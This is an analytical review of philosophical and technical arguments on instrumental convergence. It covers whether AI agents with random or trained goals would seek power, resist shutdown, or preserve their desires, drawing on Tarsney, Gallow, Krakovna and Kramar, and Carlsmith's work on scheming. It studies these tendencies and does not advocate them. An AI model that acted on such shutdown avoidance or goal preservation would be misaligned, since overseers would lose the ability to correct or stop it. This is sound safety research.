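A more demanding relation, interiority, gives a much stronger result. One option ranks above another in this sense if it offers every lottery the other offers, along with every lottery close enough to one of those. For example, suppose one option is a fixed lottery with a probability of 1/3 for each of three outcomes. An option that also lets the agent move up to one percentage point of probability from any outcome to any other ranks above it. Proposition 2 is that interiority is absolutely convergent. An agent with the higher-ranked option can improve on the best lottery in the other by moving a little probability from an outcome it values less to one it values more. Only an agent indifferent between all outcomes would gain nothing, and the third condition gives such agents zero probability.

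Tarsney adds that any such agent would run some risk of a bad outcome to get the better position, provided the risk was small enough. In the example with the percentage point, we can calculate how small. If the worst outcome is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, the fixed lottery is worth between 1/3 and 2/3, depending on the middle outcome, and moving the percentage point adds 0.01. So every agent would accept a 1.4% risk of its worst outcome in exchange for that ability, and none would accept 3%. This prediction is fairly precise despite total ignorance of the agent's goals, but only because the example specifies exactly what the agent stands to gain.

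### Survival, information and resources

Tarsney thinks these two results partly vindicate several familiar claims about convergent goals. Survival is the clearest case. An agent that has been destroyed can't influence anything, so only one lottery is available to it. If it survives, it could presumably get that same lottery by doing nothing, so survival is the larger option by inclusion. Tarsney says survival will typically rank higher by interiority too, except when the lottery after the agent's destruction lies on the boundary of those available if it survives.

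That exception is probably much more common than "typically" suggests. If any outcome can't happen once the agent is gone, its probability in that lottery is zero, so the lottery lies on the edge of the triangle. Interiority then fails, and the forecaster can conclude only that the agent is more likely than not to choose survival. Such outcomes exist whenever the agent's goals can distinguish a world where it is running from one where it isn't.

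Such goals also cast some doubt on inclusion, because a world with an idle machine in it is not quite the same as a world without one. An agent designed to want to be switched off might not be able to get exactly what it wants by surviving and doing nothing. If it could switch itself off later, it would be indifferent, and its even chance of surviving would come only from the coin.

The argument about information generalises from Maria's case. An agent that learns something for free can always act as if it hadn't, so its set of lotteries never shrinks. Tarsney connects this with the statistician I. J. Good's 1966 theorem that free information never has negative value for an expected utility maximiser. The same reasoning applies to cognitive improvements that help an agent learn more from the evidence it already has.

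Resources are a less certain case. Money, energy or computing capacity would give an agent more power by interiority if they made it better at pursuing every end, but Tarsney concedes that this involves quite a bit of idealisation.

He also concedes that most if not all real choices close off something that another option would have left open, so inclusion and interiority will rarely rank an agent's actual options. He compares these relations to infinitely repeated games, which economists use to learn about real games even though no real game goes on forever. This is a reasonable defence of the theorems as approximations, but such approximations need a lot of care. In Maria's case, a tiny drawback to asking changed the figure from 63% to 27%.

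### Reshuffling the lotteries

To rank more pairs, Tarsney drops the requirement that one option offer the same lotteries as the other. If a forecaster doesn't know what an agent wants, the power to bring about one outcome should count as much as the power to bring about another. So he allows a permutation of the outcomes before comparing the two sets of lotteries. An option gives more power by permuted inclusion if some permutation of the outcomes turns all of the other option's lotteries into ones it also offers, and it offers at least one more.

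Proposition 3 is that a random agent is at least as likely to take the option with more power, in this sense, as the one with less. By symmetry, the agent is equally likely to prefer a set of lotteries or its reshuffled copy, and adding lotteries to the copy can't make it less attractive.

But it may not make the copy more attractive to anyone who would otherwise have chosen the original. In Tarsney's example, going up leads to a fixed lottery, while going down lets the agent choose between two lotteries.

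| Lottery | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, first choice | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second choice | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the lottery for going up into the first choice after going down, so going down gives more power. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up, and one that prefers outcome 2 goes down and takes the second choice. The extra lottery appeals only to agents that would have gone down anyway, so a random agent is equally likely to go up or down.

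Permuted interiority requires the reshuffled copy to have room around it on every side, and Tarsney proves in Proposition 4 that this relation is strictly convergent. Suppose that an agent who goes down and takes the first choice can also move one percentage point of probability from any outcome to any other. Consider an agent that ranks outcome 1 slightly above outcome 2, and both well above outcome 3. Without this extra option, it went up because that was slightly better for it. Now it can go down and move the percentage point from outcome 3 to outcome 1. It gains more from this than it loses by not going up, as long as the difference in value between outcomes 1 and 2 is less than 6% of the difference between outcomes 1 and 3. So some agents who would have gone up now go down, and none switch in the other direction. In the general proof, Tarsney finds such agents by gradually changing a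 utility function that favours the original set into one that favours the copy, and looking near the point where the two sets have equal value.

Permuted interiority isn't absolutely convergent. Tarsney's example of this doesn't quite fit his definition, because the supposedly more powerful option offers only two certain outcomes and mixtures of them. These form a line segment, which has no interior in the full space of lotteries. A simple fix is to use three outcomes. One option gives an 80% chance of outcome 1 and a 10% chance of each of the others. The second offers every lottery close to one with an 80% chance of outcome 3 and a 10% chance of each of the others. The second option has more power by permuted interiority, but an agent that cares mainly about outcome 1 takes the first.

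Tarsney states all four propositions for random agents, who meet all three conditions, but the proofs don't use the same ones.

| One option has more power by | Strongest convergence | Conditions the proof needs |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Strict | Regular |
| Interiority | Absolute | Almost surely non-uniform |
| Permuted inclusion | Weak | Symmetric |
| Permuted interiority | Strict | Symmetric and regular |

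Inclusion and interiority don't need symmetry, so a critic who rejects the reshuffling of values, as Thorstad does, could still accept Propositions 1 and 2. They also hold for a prior that heavily favours the goals designers intend, as long as it leaves a little probability for everything else and none for complete indifference. The permuted relations rank more pairs of options, but anyone who relies on them has to defend the claim that an agent is as likely to have one goal as any reshuffling of it.

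### A veto or a push

Tarsney proves in Proposition 5 that if all we know about the prior is that it meets the three conditions, no measure of power can both rank every pair of options and predict what agents choose. The proof covers any number of outcomes, but three are enough to show how it works.

Under option A, the agent removes one of three outcomes, and the other two then have a probability of 1/2 each. Under option B, the agent picks one outcome, which then has a probability of 3/5, and the other two have 1/5 each. None of the four relations ranks these options. A never gives an outcome a probability above 1/2, so it can't offer B's lotteries, even if the outcomes are reordered. B can't offer A's lotteries either, because it gives every outcome a probability of at least 1/5.

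An agent with utilities of 0, 1 and 1 prefers the veto, because removing the bad outcome guarantees it 1, while the push gives it at most 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5. An agent with utilities of 1, 0 and 0 prefers the push, which gives it 3/5 instead of 1/2.

A prior could give 99% of its probability to utilities of 0, 1 and 1 in a random order, and spread the remaining 1% evenly over the whole cube. This prior is symmetric, rules nothing out, and gives no probability to complete indifference. Under it, the probability that the agent chooses A is about 99.7%. If the 99% goes to utilities of 1, 0 and 0 in a random order instead, the prior still meets all the conditions, but the probability of A is about 0.7%. A complete ranking would have to place A at least as high as B, or B at least as high as A. Either way, one of these priors would make the agent more than 99% likely to choose the other option.

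Tarsney considers a natural candidate for a complete measure of power, which averages the highest probability the agent could give to each possible set of outcomes. Over all eight sets, including the empty one, the average is 0.6875 for the veto and 0.65 for the push. The veto gives more power by this measure, yet almost no agent chooses it under the second prior.

The example depends on Tarsney's distinction between "easy to please" and "hard to please" agents. An easy-to-please agent finds most outcomes close to ideal and mainly wants protection against a few bad ones, while a hard-to-please agent finds most outcomes nearly worthless and wants to make the few good ones more likely. Tarsney also describes an agent whose utilities mostly lie close together with a few outliers, which will want influence over those extreme outcomes, and one whose utilities form a high cluster and a low one,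 which will want to secure an outcome in the high cluster but won't care much which. These types value different kinds of power, so a forecaster who doesn't know which type is more common has no basis for weighing one kind against another. Tarsney concludes that any definition of power that ignores how a class of agents comes to have its goals will either leave some pairs unranked or fail to predict what the agents choose.

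### How the prior sets the number

For the choice between the veto and the push, one can calculate how the answer depends on the prior. The figures that follow are new and not Tarsney's. Call the agent's utilities u1, u2 and u3, from lowest to highest. The veto is worth (u2 + u3)/2, since the agent removes its worst outcome. The push is worth (u1 + u2 + 3u3)/5. Comparing the two shows that the agent chooses A exactly when

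2(u2 − u1) > u3 − u2.

Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change this inequality or any choice an expected utility maximiser makes. So we can set the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1, and only the middle outcome's position between them matters. The agent chooses the veto if the middle outcome is above 1/3. Maria's is at 0.6, so she would take the veto, which gives her an expected utility of 0.8 instead of 0.72.

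The probability that an agent chooses A is therefore the probability that its middle outcome lies above that point. The table gives this probability for several priors under which the three utilities are independent and identically distributed.

| Each utility is | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|
| A uniform draw raised to the tenth power | 18% |
| An exponential draw | 50% |
| A uniform draw | 67% |
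| A normal draw (a bell curve) | 68% |
| The mirror image of an exponential draw | 80% |
| 1 minus the tenth power of a uniform draw | 93% |

Uniform draws don't bunch towards either end. Nagaraja, Bharath and Zhang (2017) note in *Spacings Around An Order Statistic* that the gaps between the draws are exchangeable, so they are equally likely to come in any order. Given the worst and best of three uniform utilities, the middle one is equally likely to be anywhere between them, so it lies more than one-third of the way from worst to best with probability 2/3.

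Under an exponential distribution, higher values are steadily rarer, as one might expect for a hard-to-please agent. *The location of the largest exponential spacing and Euler's generalized pentagonal numbers* (Henze, 2026) gives the standard result that the gaps between such draws are independent and exponential, with averages that grow towards the top. With three draws, the lower gap averages 1/2 and the upper gap averages 1. Twice the lower gap therefore has the same distribution as the upper gap, so each is equally likely to be the larger, and the probability of A is 1/2.

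Reversing the exponential distribution gives an agent that is easy to please. The lower gap then averages 1 and the upper gap 1/2, so twice the lower gap averages 2. The chance that one independent exponential quantity exceeds another is its average divided by the sum of both averages, so twice the lower gap exceeds the upper gap with probability 2/(2 + 1/2) = 4/5.

Exponential and normal draws can fall outside the range from 0 to 1 that Tarsney uses, but one can rescale each set of three utilities so that the worst and best land at random points within it. The resulting prior meets all his conditions, and every agent makes the same choices as before.

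Assuming that utilities are independent and identically distributed barely narrows the range. Under the prior in the first row, half of all outcomes are worth less than a thousandth of the maximum, and fewer than one agent in five takes the veto. Raising the draws to a higher power brings the probability of taking the veto arbitrarily close to 0%, and doing the same in the last row brings it arbitrarily close to 100%.

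A stronger assumption is enough to rank the two options. If the distribution of each utility is continuous and symmetric about its mean, as the uniform and normal distributions are, the probability of A is at least 1/2. Reflecting the utilities about the mean turns a middle outcome 40% of the way up the range into one 60% of the way up, and both are equally likely. The middle outcome therefore lies in the upper half of the range half the time. All agents in those cases choose the veto, and so do those whose middle outcome lies between a third and a half of the way up.

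An ignorant forecaster might add a fourth condition, that a goal is no more likely than its exact reverse. This seems about as plausible as symmetry between outcomes, and it would rank the veto at least as high as the push, but it still wouldn't produce a complete ranking. Suppose one option lets the agent assign probabilities of 55%, 35% and 10% to the three outcomes in any order, and another lets it assign either 48%, 48% and 4% or 56%, 22% and 22%, also in any order. If the agent values the best outcome at 1, the worst at 0 and the middle one at exactly 0.5, it prefers the first option, which has an expected value of 0.725 against 0.72 for the second. If the middle outcome is almost as good as the best or almost as bad as the worst, the agent prefers the second. A prior that treats every goal and its reverse alike can put most of its probability on either kind of agent, so it can favor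 either option.

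## The view that random desires favour power only weakly

Treating a goal and its exact reverse as equally likely isn't enough to rank every pair of options. Gallow adds the assumption that an agent's values for different outcomes are independent of each other. He concludes that an agent with random desires has a few biases, but they are weak and aren't clearly connected to seeking power.

His agent is a superintelligence called Sia. He calls each way things could turn out, as far as Sia knows, a world. A world covers the whole of history, so Sia can have preferences about futures in which she no longer exists. Her desires work as a utility function and assign a number to each of finitely many worlds. Gallow describes these desires as "sampled randomly" if the forecaster's prior meets three conditions:

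1. The expected number is the same for every world. Call it μ.
2. For each world, the number is as likely to exceed μ by a given amount as to fall short of it by that amount.
3. The numbers for different worlds are independent, so learning how much Sia likes some worlds reveals nothing about how much she likes the others.

Gallow thinks anyone who accepts the orthogonality thesis should want a prior like this, because it isn't biased towards particular desires. Gallow's conditions are neither stronger nor weaker than Tarsney's. They allow some worlds to have a wider spread of possible values than others, which Tarsney's symmetric prior rules out, but they don't allow the values of different outcomes to depend on each other, as Tarsney's prior does.

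### Small worlds and grand worlds

The results also depend on how much detail a world includes. In a small-world decision, at least one world could result from two different acts. For example, when Maria considers asking her colleague about the post, "Maria gets the post" might be treated as a single world, whether or not she asked. In a grand-world decision, the description of each world includes at least the act the agent chose. Getting the post after asking and getting it without asking are then different worlds, and Maria may value them differently.

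Gallow shows why this matters with a decision in which Sia can either bring about a world of her choice with certainty or choose an uncertain act that might lead to any of them. In a small-world version, no desires make the uncertain act better than all the others, because she could bring about her favourite world instead. In a grand-world version, she might prefer the uncertain act because she would rather not know what the future holds. He proves that for any act in any grand-world decision, infinitely many desires make that act the single best one.

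He thinks real agents face grand-world decisions. Suppose Sia wants to calculate digits of pi and could take a break to repurpose humanity's atoms. A forecaster shouldn't ignore the possibility that she would rather keep calculating.

### One choice at a time

Gallow proves that in one-off decisions, for any two acts A and B, Sia is as likely to prefer A to B as B to A. One way to see this is to reflect her desires around μ, so that a world worth μ + 3 becomes worth μ − 3. The reflected desires are as likely as the originals, and they reverse her preference between A and B.

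Under this prior, the probability that Maria applies is 50% whether her chance of getting the post is 90% or 10%. The stranger who put the probability at 70% knew that she would rather get the post than fail, but Gallow's forecaster doesn't even know that, and half the agents he considers would rather fail.

With three or more acts, the probabilities can differ. Suppose the values of all worlds are independent draws from one normal distribution with standard deviation σ. From the forecaster's point of view, Sia's expected utility for act A then has a standard deviation of

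σ × √(Σ P_A(W)²)

where P_A(W) is the probability of world W if she does A, and the sum runs over all worlds. The square root is 1 if A leads to one world for certain, 0.71 if it is a toss-up between two, and 0.1 if its probability is spread evenly over a hundred. An act with many possible results averages good ones with bad ones, so its expected utility is probably close to μ. An act with a single certain result is more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst. Sia is therefore more likely to choose an act the less it leaves to chance.

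In Gallow's example, the agent chooses among three acts with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. The differences remain modest in more lopsided cases. If one act has a certain result and the other two each spread their probability evenly over four worlds, the agent chooses the certain act with a probability of 40% and each of the others with a probability of 30%.

He also proves that in a grand-world decision with n acts, Sia chooses each act with probability at least 1/2^(n−1), which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four. An act has a higher expected utility than any one rival half the time, and is more likely to beat the next rival if it has already beaten others. The probability approaches this minimum when an act leaves far more to chance than its rivals. Its expected utility is then almost exactly μ, so it is best only if every rival falls below μ.

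The result about pairs also implies that no act in a one-off decision can have a probability above 50% of being the best. The best act has to beat every rival, and any given act beats a particular rival only half the time.

Gallow sees no reason to think that the means on Bostrom's list generally leave less to chance. Sia can't know what she will choose once she is cleverer, so enhancing her own cognition might leave more to chance. If she is a very disruptive agent, her survival might also make the future less predictable. Eliminating humanity might make later history easier to predict, but the outcome of the attempt would depend on how people responded. A bias towards an act also doesn't make the act likely. Gallow notes that people who pick a number between one and a billion favour round numbers but are still unlikely to pick 500,000,000.

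### Choices that lead to more choices

Power is mostly useful for what an agent can do later, so one-off decisions are a poor place to look for a bias towards it. Gallow considers two ways an agent might handle a decision with several stages. A resolute agent picks the best complete plan at the start and sticks to it. A sophisticated agent works out what it would choose at each later stage and picks its first step accordingly.

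In his main example, Take or Wait, Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for a different prize tomorrow. Suppose there are ten prizes with IID values, waiting carries no penalty, and she must take the last prize if she reaches it. The first prize is the best of the ten with probability 1/10, so she takes it 10% of the time and waits 90%. A resolute Sia waits this often because nine of the ten plans begin with waiting, and a sophisticated Sia does so because she compares the first prize with the best of the other nine.

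Any two prizes are still equally likely to be preferred, so we can infer little about the first step from the result about pairs. Jeremy Gillen made this objection in a reply to Gallow. He argued that the question is whether the best plan is likely to begin with something like improving one's technology. That could be almost certain even if any two complete plans are equally likely to be preferred. The 50% ceiling applies to a complete plan, but not to a first step that many plans share.

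Earlier in the same exchange, in the comments on his 2023 draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow said that two biases compete when an agent can begin by seeking power. More plans begin by seeking power than begin otherwise, which makes the agent more likely to start that way, but those plans also tend to leave more to chance, which makes it less likely to. He said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in Gillen's example.

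In a simple version of another of Gallow's cases, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game with her alive, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. With at most two rounds, and the values of the five possible endings drawn independently from one normal distribution, Sia plays in the first round with a probability of 64%. If her three plans (playing zero, one or two rounds) were equally likely, it would be 67%, so the certainty of the safe option reduces the figure only slightly. Allowing more rounds would make her more likely to play.

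Gallow uses this case to separate a bias towards having more choices later from a bias towards survival. Sia plays because playing might lead to further choices, although it might also kill her. The result depends on a prior that doesn't distinguish death from any other ending. If there is only one round, that prior gives a 50% probability that she plays.

Gallow finds the preservation of desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between two prizes, or change them so that she will choose the first. Keeping them lets her choose whichever of two worlds she now prefers, while changing them leads to a third, in which she has the first prize and different desires. With IID values, she keeps her desires with probability 2/3. If she cared only about which prize she got, the probability would be 3/4, since half of agents would prefer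 the second prize and lose by changing, and the rest would be indifferent and could toss a coin. Both calculations assume that she judges the change by her present desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, in *Philosophical Studies*, disputes the broader claim that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

None of this settles whether Sia would want to get rid of people. People might threaten her existence or her desires, but Gallow points out that other agents also tend to force more decisions on her, so she might face fewer choices in a future without them.

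### When similar worlds have similar values

Two readers of Gallow's draft objected to the independence condition because an agent that likes one world will usually like others that share its features. One of them suggested using a Gaussian process instead, which draws values for all worlds together so that similar worlds tend to get similar values.

This objection is stronger for grand worlds. If getting the post after asking a colleague and getting it without asking have independent values, then whether Maria asked can matter to her as much as whether she got the post. Very few people are like that. With independent uniform values for every world, the probability that she asks is about 52%. Correlation strengthens the case for seeking information here, because the probability rises to 63% if the two versions of each outcome have almost the same value. This is the same figure as for shared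 outcomes when indifferent agents toss a coin.

Dropping independence can make the case for seeking power much stronger. Gillen proposed an environment in which an agent can make small changes to the world, or first improve its technology and then make changes ten times as large. In a simplified version on a line, the agent can end up at −1 or +1 without better technology, or at −10 or +10 with it. If the agent's values for these four end points are IID, it improves its technology half the time. If it instead wants to get as far as possible in one direction, and either direction is equally likely, it improves its technology every time. This second prior satisfies Gallow's first two conditions and violates only independence. For any two end points, the agent is still equally likely to prefer either one, so his result about pairs still holds even though the agent is certain to choose technology.

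Correlation among the outcomes that power makes available has the opposite effect. In Take or Wait, suppose the nine later prizes resemble each other but not the first. The table gives the probability that Sia waits if all the values come from the same normal distribution.

| Correlation between any two later prizes | Probability of waiting |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 79% |
| 0.9 | 63% |
| 1 | 50% |

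At a correlation of 1, nine of her options have the same value, so she is choosing between only two prizes. Thorstad makes a similar point against Turner and colleagues' theorems with a case called Dreamland. He replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, which the agent can move between but never leave. If the network is large enough, the agent would enter it under most reshufflings of its goals, so designers could apparently make an agent safe by telling it about Dreamland. One possible reply is that a sophisticated agent would see that these states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad sympathises with that reply, but says it undermines the inference from the number of options to the avoidance of shutdown. Suppose Dreamland has 91 states and there are nine alternatives elsewhere. With IID values, the agent enters Dreamland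 91% of the time. If all Dreamland's states share a single random value, that falls to 10%.

So correlation favours power when power lets the agent get more of something it already cares about, and counts against power when the extra options are near duplicates. It is hard to say which case is more common without knowing something about the agent's goals.

The objection also applies to Tarsney's symmetry assumption, although he doesn't assume independence. If every permutation of a goal is equally likely, the values of every pair of outcomes must be equally correlated, so the values of similar outcomes can't be more correlated than those of dissimilar ones. His results about inclusion and interiority don't need symmetry, so the objection doesn't apply to them.

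One of the readers who objected to independence had a more basic complaint, that talk of a randomly selected goal is arbitrary at best. That reader thought the only non-arbitrary distribution is the one that actual training procedures produce.

### Where Gallow and Tarsney differ

Gallow finds that any two acts are equally likely to be preferred, while Tarsney finds that an agent is often more likely to choose more power. These results are compatible because Gallow's result about pairs concerns single lotteries, and none of Tarsney's relations counts one single lottery as having more power than another. Tarsney compares sets of lotteries. When Gallow also compares sets, in Take or Wait, he too finds a bias towards the larger set.

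They disagree more substantially about whether different acts can lead to the same outcome. Inclusion never holds in a grand-world decision, because no world can come about through both acts. Interiority and permuted interiority also fail, because each option gives zero probability to every world the other can lead to and so cannot be an interior point. Permuted inclusion can still hold, but on Tarsney's assumptions it guarantees only that the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful option as the other.

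Small drawbacks also affect the two models differently. When Maria's outcomes were shared, a tiny drawback to asking her colleague lowered the probability from 63% to 27%. In a grand world, where outcomes are separate and independent, the probability is only 52%, but the same drawback barely changes it because almost nobody is indifferent.

Tarsney briefly considers agents that care about their own actions as well as the results, which grand worlds allow. He concedes that no goal would then be absolutely convergent, because an agent might have an arbitrarily strong aversion to seeking power. But a forecaster who knows nothing about the agent has no more reason to expect an aversion than an attraction. He therefore thinks such agents might still be more likely than not to choose the more powerful option. Take or Wait is evidence for this view, since Sia can have any attitude to waiting and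 still waits 90% of the time.

Tarsney also answers Gallow's complaint that some definitions make it trivially true that power is valuable. Gallow was criticising a definition based on the agent's own ends, which Tarsney's definitions don't mention. Tarsney admits that his first two results are mathematically elementary, but he thinks they matter because they show that some agents would give something up or take risks to gain power.

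Both philosophers find some truth in instrumental convergence, but neither derives a probability of catastrophe from it. Thorstad takes Gallow's work to show that nobody can establish a problematic kind of power-seeking without substantive assumptions about agents and their motivations. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, writing in *Philosophy of AI*, are more cautious. They say Gallow shows that some traditional arguments may fail if one is totally ignorant of an AI system's goals, but they consider it an open question how strong such arguments are, and cite Tarsney's work.

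### What it means to promote a goal

Gallow grants that resources would probably be useful to Sia and asks whether she would pursue them. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, questions whether she would even have a reason to acquire them.

Sharadin starts from the widely accepted view that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something exactly when doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. Someone who wants to stay dry has such a reason to put up an umbrella, but not if the umbrella is full of holes. On this view, Bostrom's argument needs the premise that acquiring extreme amounts of physical resources promotes almost any goal a superintelligent agent might have. Sharadin argues that whether this is true depends on what promoting a goal means. He considers two accounts from the philosophical literature, one based on probability and the other on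 how well an action fits a goal, and contends that both undermine the premise.

Whether an action promotes a goal can depend heavily on how "promotes" is defined. If it means making success more likely, the answer depends on what the action is compared with. Buying a fleet of lorries might make a quart of milk more likely to arrive this afternoon than doing nothing would, but probably less likely than walking to the shop would.

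Sharadin's doubt affects Bostrom's informal argument more than the calculations. An expected utility maximiser compares the expected utilities of its options, so neither Gallow nor Tarsney needs a separate account of promotion to work out which option it will take.

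## The view that the distribution must come from training

Gallow's reader had a good reason to prefer the distribution that training produces. Developers run a particular learning algorithm on particular data, which makes some goals far more likely than others, and a forecaster who knows something about that process should use that knowledge. But many goals produce the same behaviour in training and different behaviour afterwards, so the forecaster still has to decide how to spread probability over them.

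### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar call a goal, by which they mean a reward function, training-compatible if the agent's behaviour on its training data would be optimal for that goal. Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training the coin was always at the end of the level, so reaching the coin and reaching the end were both training-compatible goals. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

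The theorem concerns an agent in a state it never visited in training. One action there is certain to shut it down, which gives it the reward for the shutdown state once. The other actions keep it running, and some lead to states it can visit repeatedly. Let s be the reward for shutdown, r the reward for one of these repeatable states, and V the number of visits the agent can expect to make there, with later visits discounted. If the agent can go there at once and stay forever, V is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount rate. This is 2 when γ is 0.5 and 100 when γ is 0.99.

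If shutdown is optimal, s is at least r × V. Since V is greater than 1 and rewards are never negative, s must be larger than r, unless both are zero. Swapping the two rewards makes the revisitable state worth s per visit, or s × V in total, and shutdown worth only r, so an agent with the swapped rewards stays on. Neither state appeared in the training data, so the swap doesn't affect how well the agent's training behaviour serves its goal, and the new goal is training-compatible too.

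If there are n revisitable states with V above 1, every compatible goal that favours shutdown has n compatible partners that favour avoiding it. No two goals that favour shutdown share a partner, for the same reason as in the environment with two rooms. So at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, which is half with one revisitable state and 90% with nine. If the agent's goal is drawn uniformly from the training-compatible set, the agent avoids shutdown with probability at least n/(n + 1). As the discount rate approaches 1, V rises above 1 for every revisitable state within reach, so n rises to the total number of those states.

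The true probability can be much higher than the bound. With one revisitable state where the agent can stay forever, a discount rate of 0.99 and independent uniform rewards between 0 and 1, the agent accepts shutdown only if s is more than 100 times r. That happens 0.5% of the time, so the agent avoids shutdown with a probability of 99.5%. This figure depends heavily on the agent receiving s only once. In Turner and colleagues' environment, an agent that has shut down keeps collecting the reward for that state, which would make the probability here 50%. The sign of the rewards matters even more. If the agent still receives s only once but rewards lie between −1 and 0, staying on brings a negative reward at every step, and the agent avoids shutdown only 0.5% of the time.

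### What the uniform draw leaves out

Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions and call for research on how likely they are to hold. The agent must learn a goal and give enough weight to future rewards. The environment must have finitely many states and actions, and the rewards must not be negative. Their result depends most on the assumptions that no training state is reachable from the new state and that training is equally likely to produce any of the compatible goals.

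The proof can reshuffle rewards freely because the agent cannot return from the new states to the old ones. If it could, it would compare shutdown with rewards that training did constrain, and reshuffling those might make its training behaviour suboptimal. The proof also seems to require that no untried action in a training state leads to a new state. If one did, a large reward in that new state would have given the agent a reason to take the action during training, and the reshuffled goal would no longer be in the compatible set.

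When the break is complete, training provides no information about the rewards that matter for the choice, so the forecaster has only a symmetric prior over the part of the environment that training did not cover. So although the theorem is about trained agents, the tendency to avoid shutdown comes from the same counting as before, and training does not remove it.

The CoinRun agent is some evidence against this kind of uniform draw. If its goal had assigned arbitrary numbers to the states of the new levels, it would have had no reason to keep running to the end of them. It seems to have carried over a feature of the states it knew. This matters even if the theorem is meant to predict only whether an agent avoids shutdown, and not where it goes instead. If goals attach to features, the shutdown state also gets its reward from features it shares with familiar states. An agent that learned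 in training to value obeying the word "stop" would value it in the new state too, and swapping that value for another would change what the agent did in training.

Researchers could test these possibilities by training many agents on the same data from different random starting points, then offering them shutdown in new environments with one, three or nine revisitable states. Under the uniform draw, at most 50%, 25% and 10% of the agents, respectively, should accept. If acceptance depends instead on how closely the shutdown option resembles something from training, the uniform draw is the wrong prior.

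### Shorter goals and longer goals

A different weighting can reverse the forecast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine of ten training-compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown and one favours accepting it. Equal weights give a 90% probability of avoiding shutdown. A simplicity prior halves a goal's weight for every extra bit in its description. If the accepting goal's description is 5 bits shorter than each of the others, it has a weight of 32 against a combined 9 for the rest, and the probability of avoiding shutdown falls to 9/41, or 22%.

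| Length of the accepting goal's description | Probability of avoiding shutdown |
|---|---|
| 5 bits longer than the others | 99.7% |
| The same | 90% |
| 3.2 bits shorter | 50% |
| 5 bits shorter | 22% |
| 10 bits shorter | 0.9% |

Each bit doubles the odds, so the millionfold bias that might be necessary to make Pac-Man accept an early death corresponds to only about 20 bits.

The answer then depends on how one measures length. In *Scheming AIs*, a 2023 report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, Carlsmith separates several things people mean when they call an AI's algorithm simple. One, from the researcher Evan Hubinger, is the length of the program you would get by rewriting the algorithm in a language such as Python. This resembles Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output on a chosen universal computer. The length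 depends on the language, but any such language can imitate any other with an interpreter, so the two measurements differ by at most a constant, which people often ignore. Carlsmith isn't sure when that is safe. It clearly isn't safe in the example with ten goals, where a 5-bit difference takes the probability from 90% to 22%. Lengths measured in a language with a single built-in instruction for "obey the off switch" and in one without it could easily differ by more than that.

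Another measure counts the parameters that the network uses to encode a goal. Carlsmith prefers this one because it doesn't require choosing a language, and because training could plausibly favour goals that use fewer parameters, since the freed parameters can do something else that earns reward. He also warns against defining "simpler" as "more probable beforehand", because that would make it trivially true that simpler goals are more likely.

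Carlsmith tries to estimate how many parameters a simpler goal could save. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and represents at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters, or a millionth of the model. But the model needs these concepts anyway to represent its surroundings, so making one of them a goal may only require extra parameters to point to it. An efficient code can pick out one of 2^50 concepts using an average of at most 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, that is a twenty-billionth of the model. Carlsmith therefore suspects that the differences in simplicity between goals are very small.

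Whether 50 bits is small depends on why training favours simplicity. If the only reason is that spare parameters are useful elsewhere, 50 out of a trillion will hardly matter. If a goal's probability halves with every bit, a 50-bit difference changes the odds by a factor of about 10^15, however large the network is. The same estimate could make simplicity nearly irrelevant or decisive, so it is a mistake to switch between these mechanisms without saying so.

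To test a simplicity prior, researchers would have to fix the measure of length before seeing any results. They could then design tasks compatible with several goals of known length and check whether the frequency of each goal falls by the predicted factor for each extra bit of length. A strong simplicity prior also predicts some strange goals. In Carlsmith's example, an agent that spent its whole training collecting gold coins might end up wanting to maximise hydrogen if that is the simplest long-term goal, though he doubts this would happen. If agents' goals reliably stay close to whatever training made salient, description length alone can't be the right weighting.

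### Drawing a network's weights at random

A neural network comes with a prior of its own, which requires no choice of programming language. Its weights, the numerical settings that training adjusts, determine which output it gives for each input. If one draws the weights at random, as engineers do before training starts, some input–output functions turn up much more often than others. Let P(f) be the probability of getting the function f in this way. To take account of training data S, one discards every draw that doesn't fit the data, which leaves

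P(f | S) = P(f)/P(S)

for each function that fits and zero for the rest. P(S) is the total probability of all the functions that fit.

Developers usually train large networks by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a small batch of examples, rather than by drawing weights at random until a set works. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, asked whether the two methods find the same functions. For each experiment, they trained between ten thousand and a million copies of a network from different starting points and counted how often each way of labelling the test examples appeared. They estimated the corresponding probabilities under random drawing with an approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks. The two sets of probabilities agreed closely for several kinds of network, on data that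 included images and film reviews. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the bias towards functions that work well on new data comes mainly from the network's structure, and that gradient descent makes a smaller difference.

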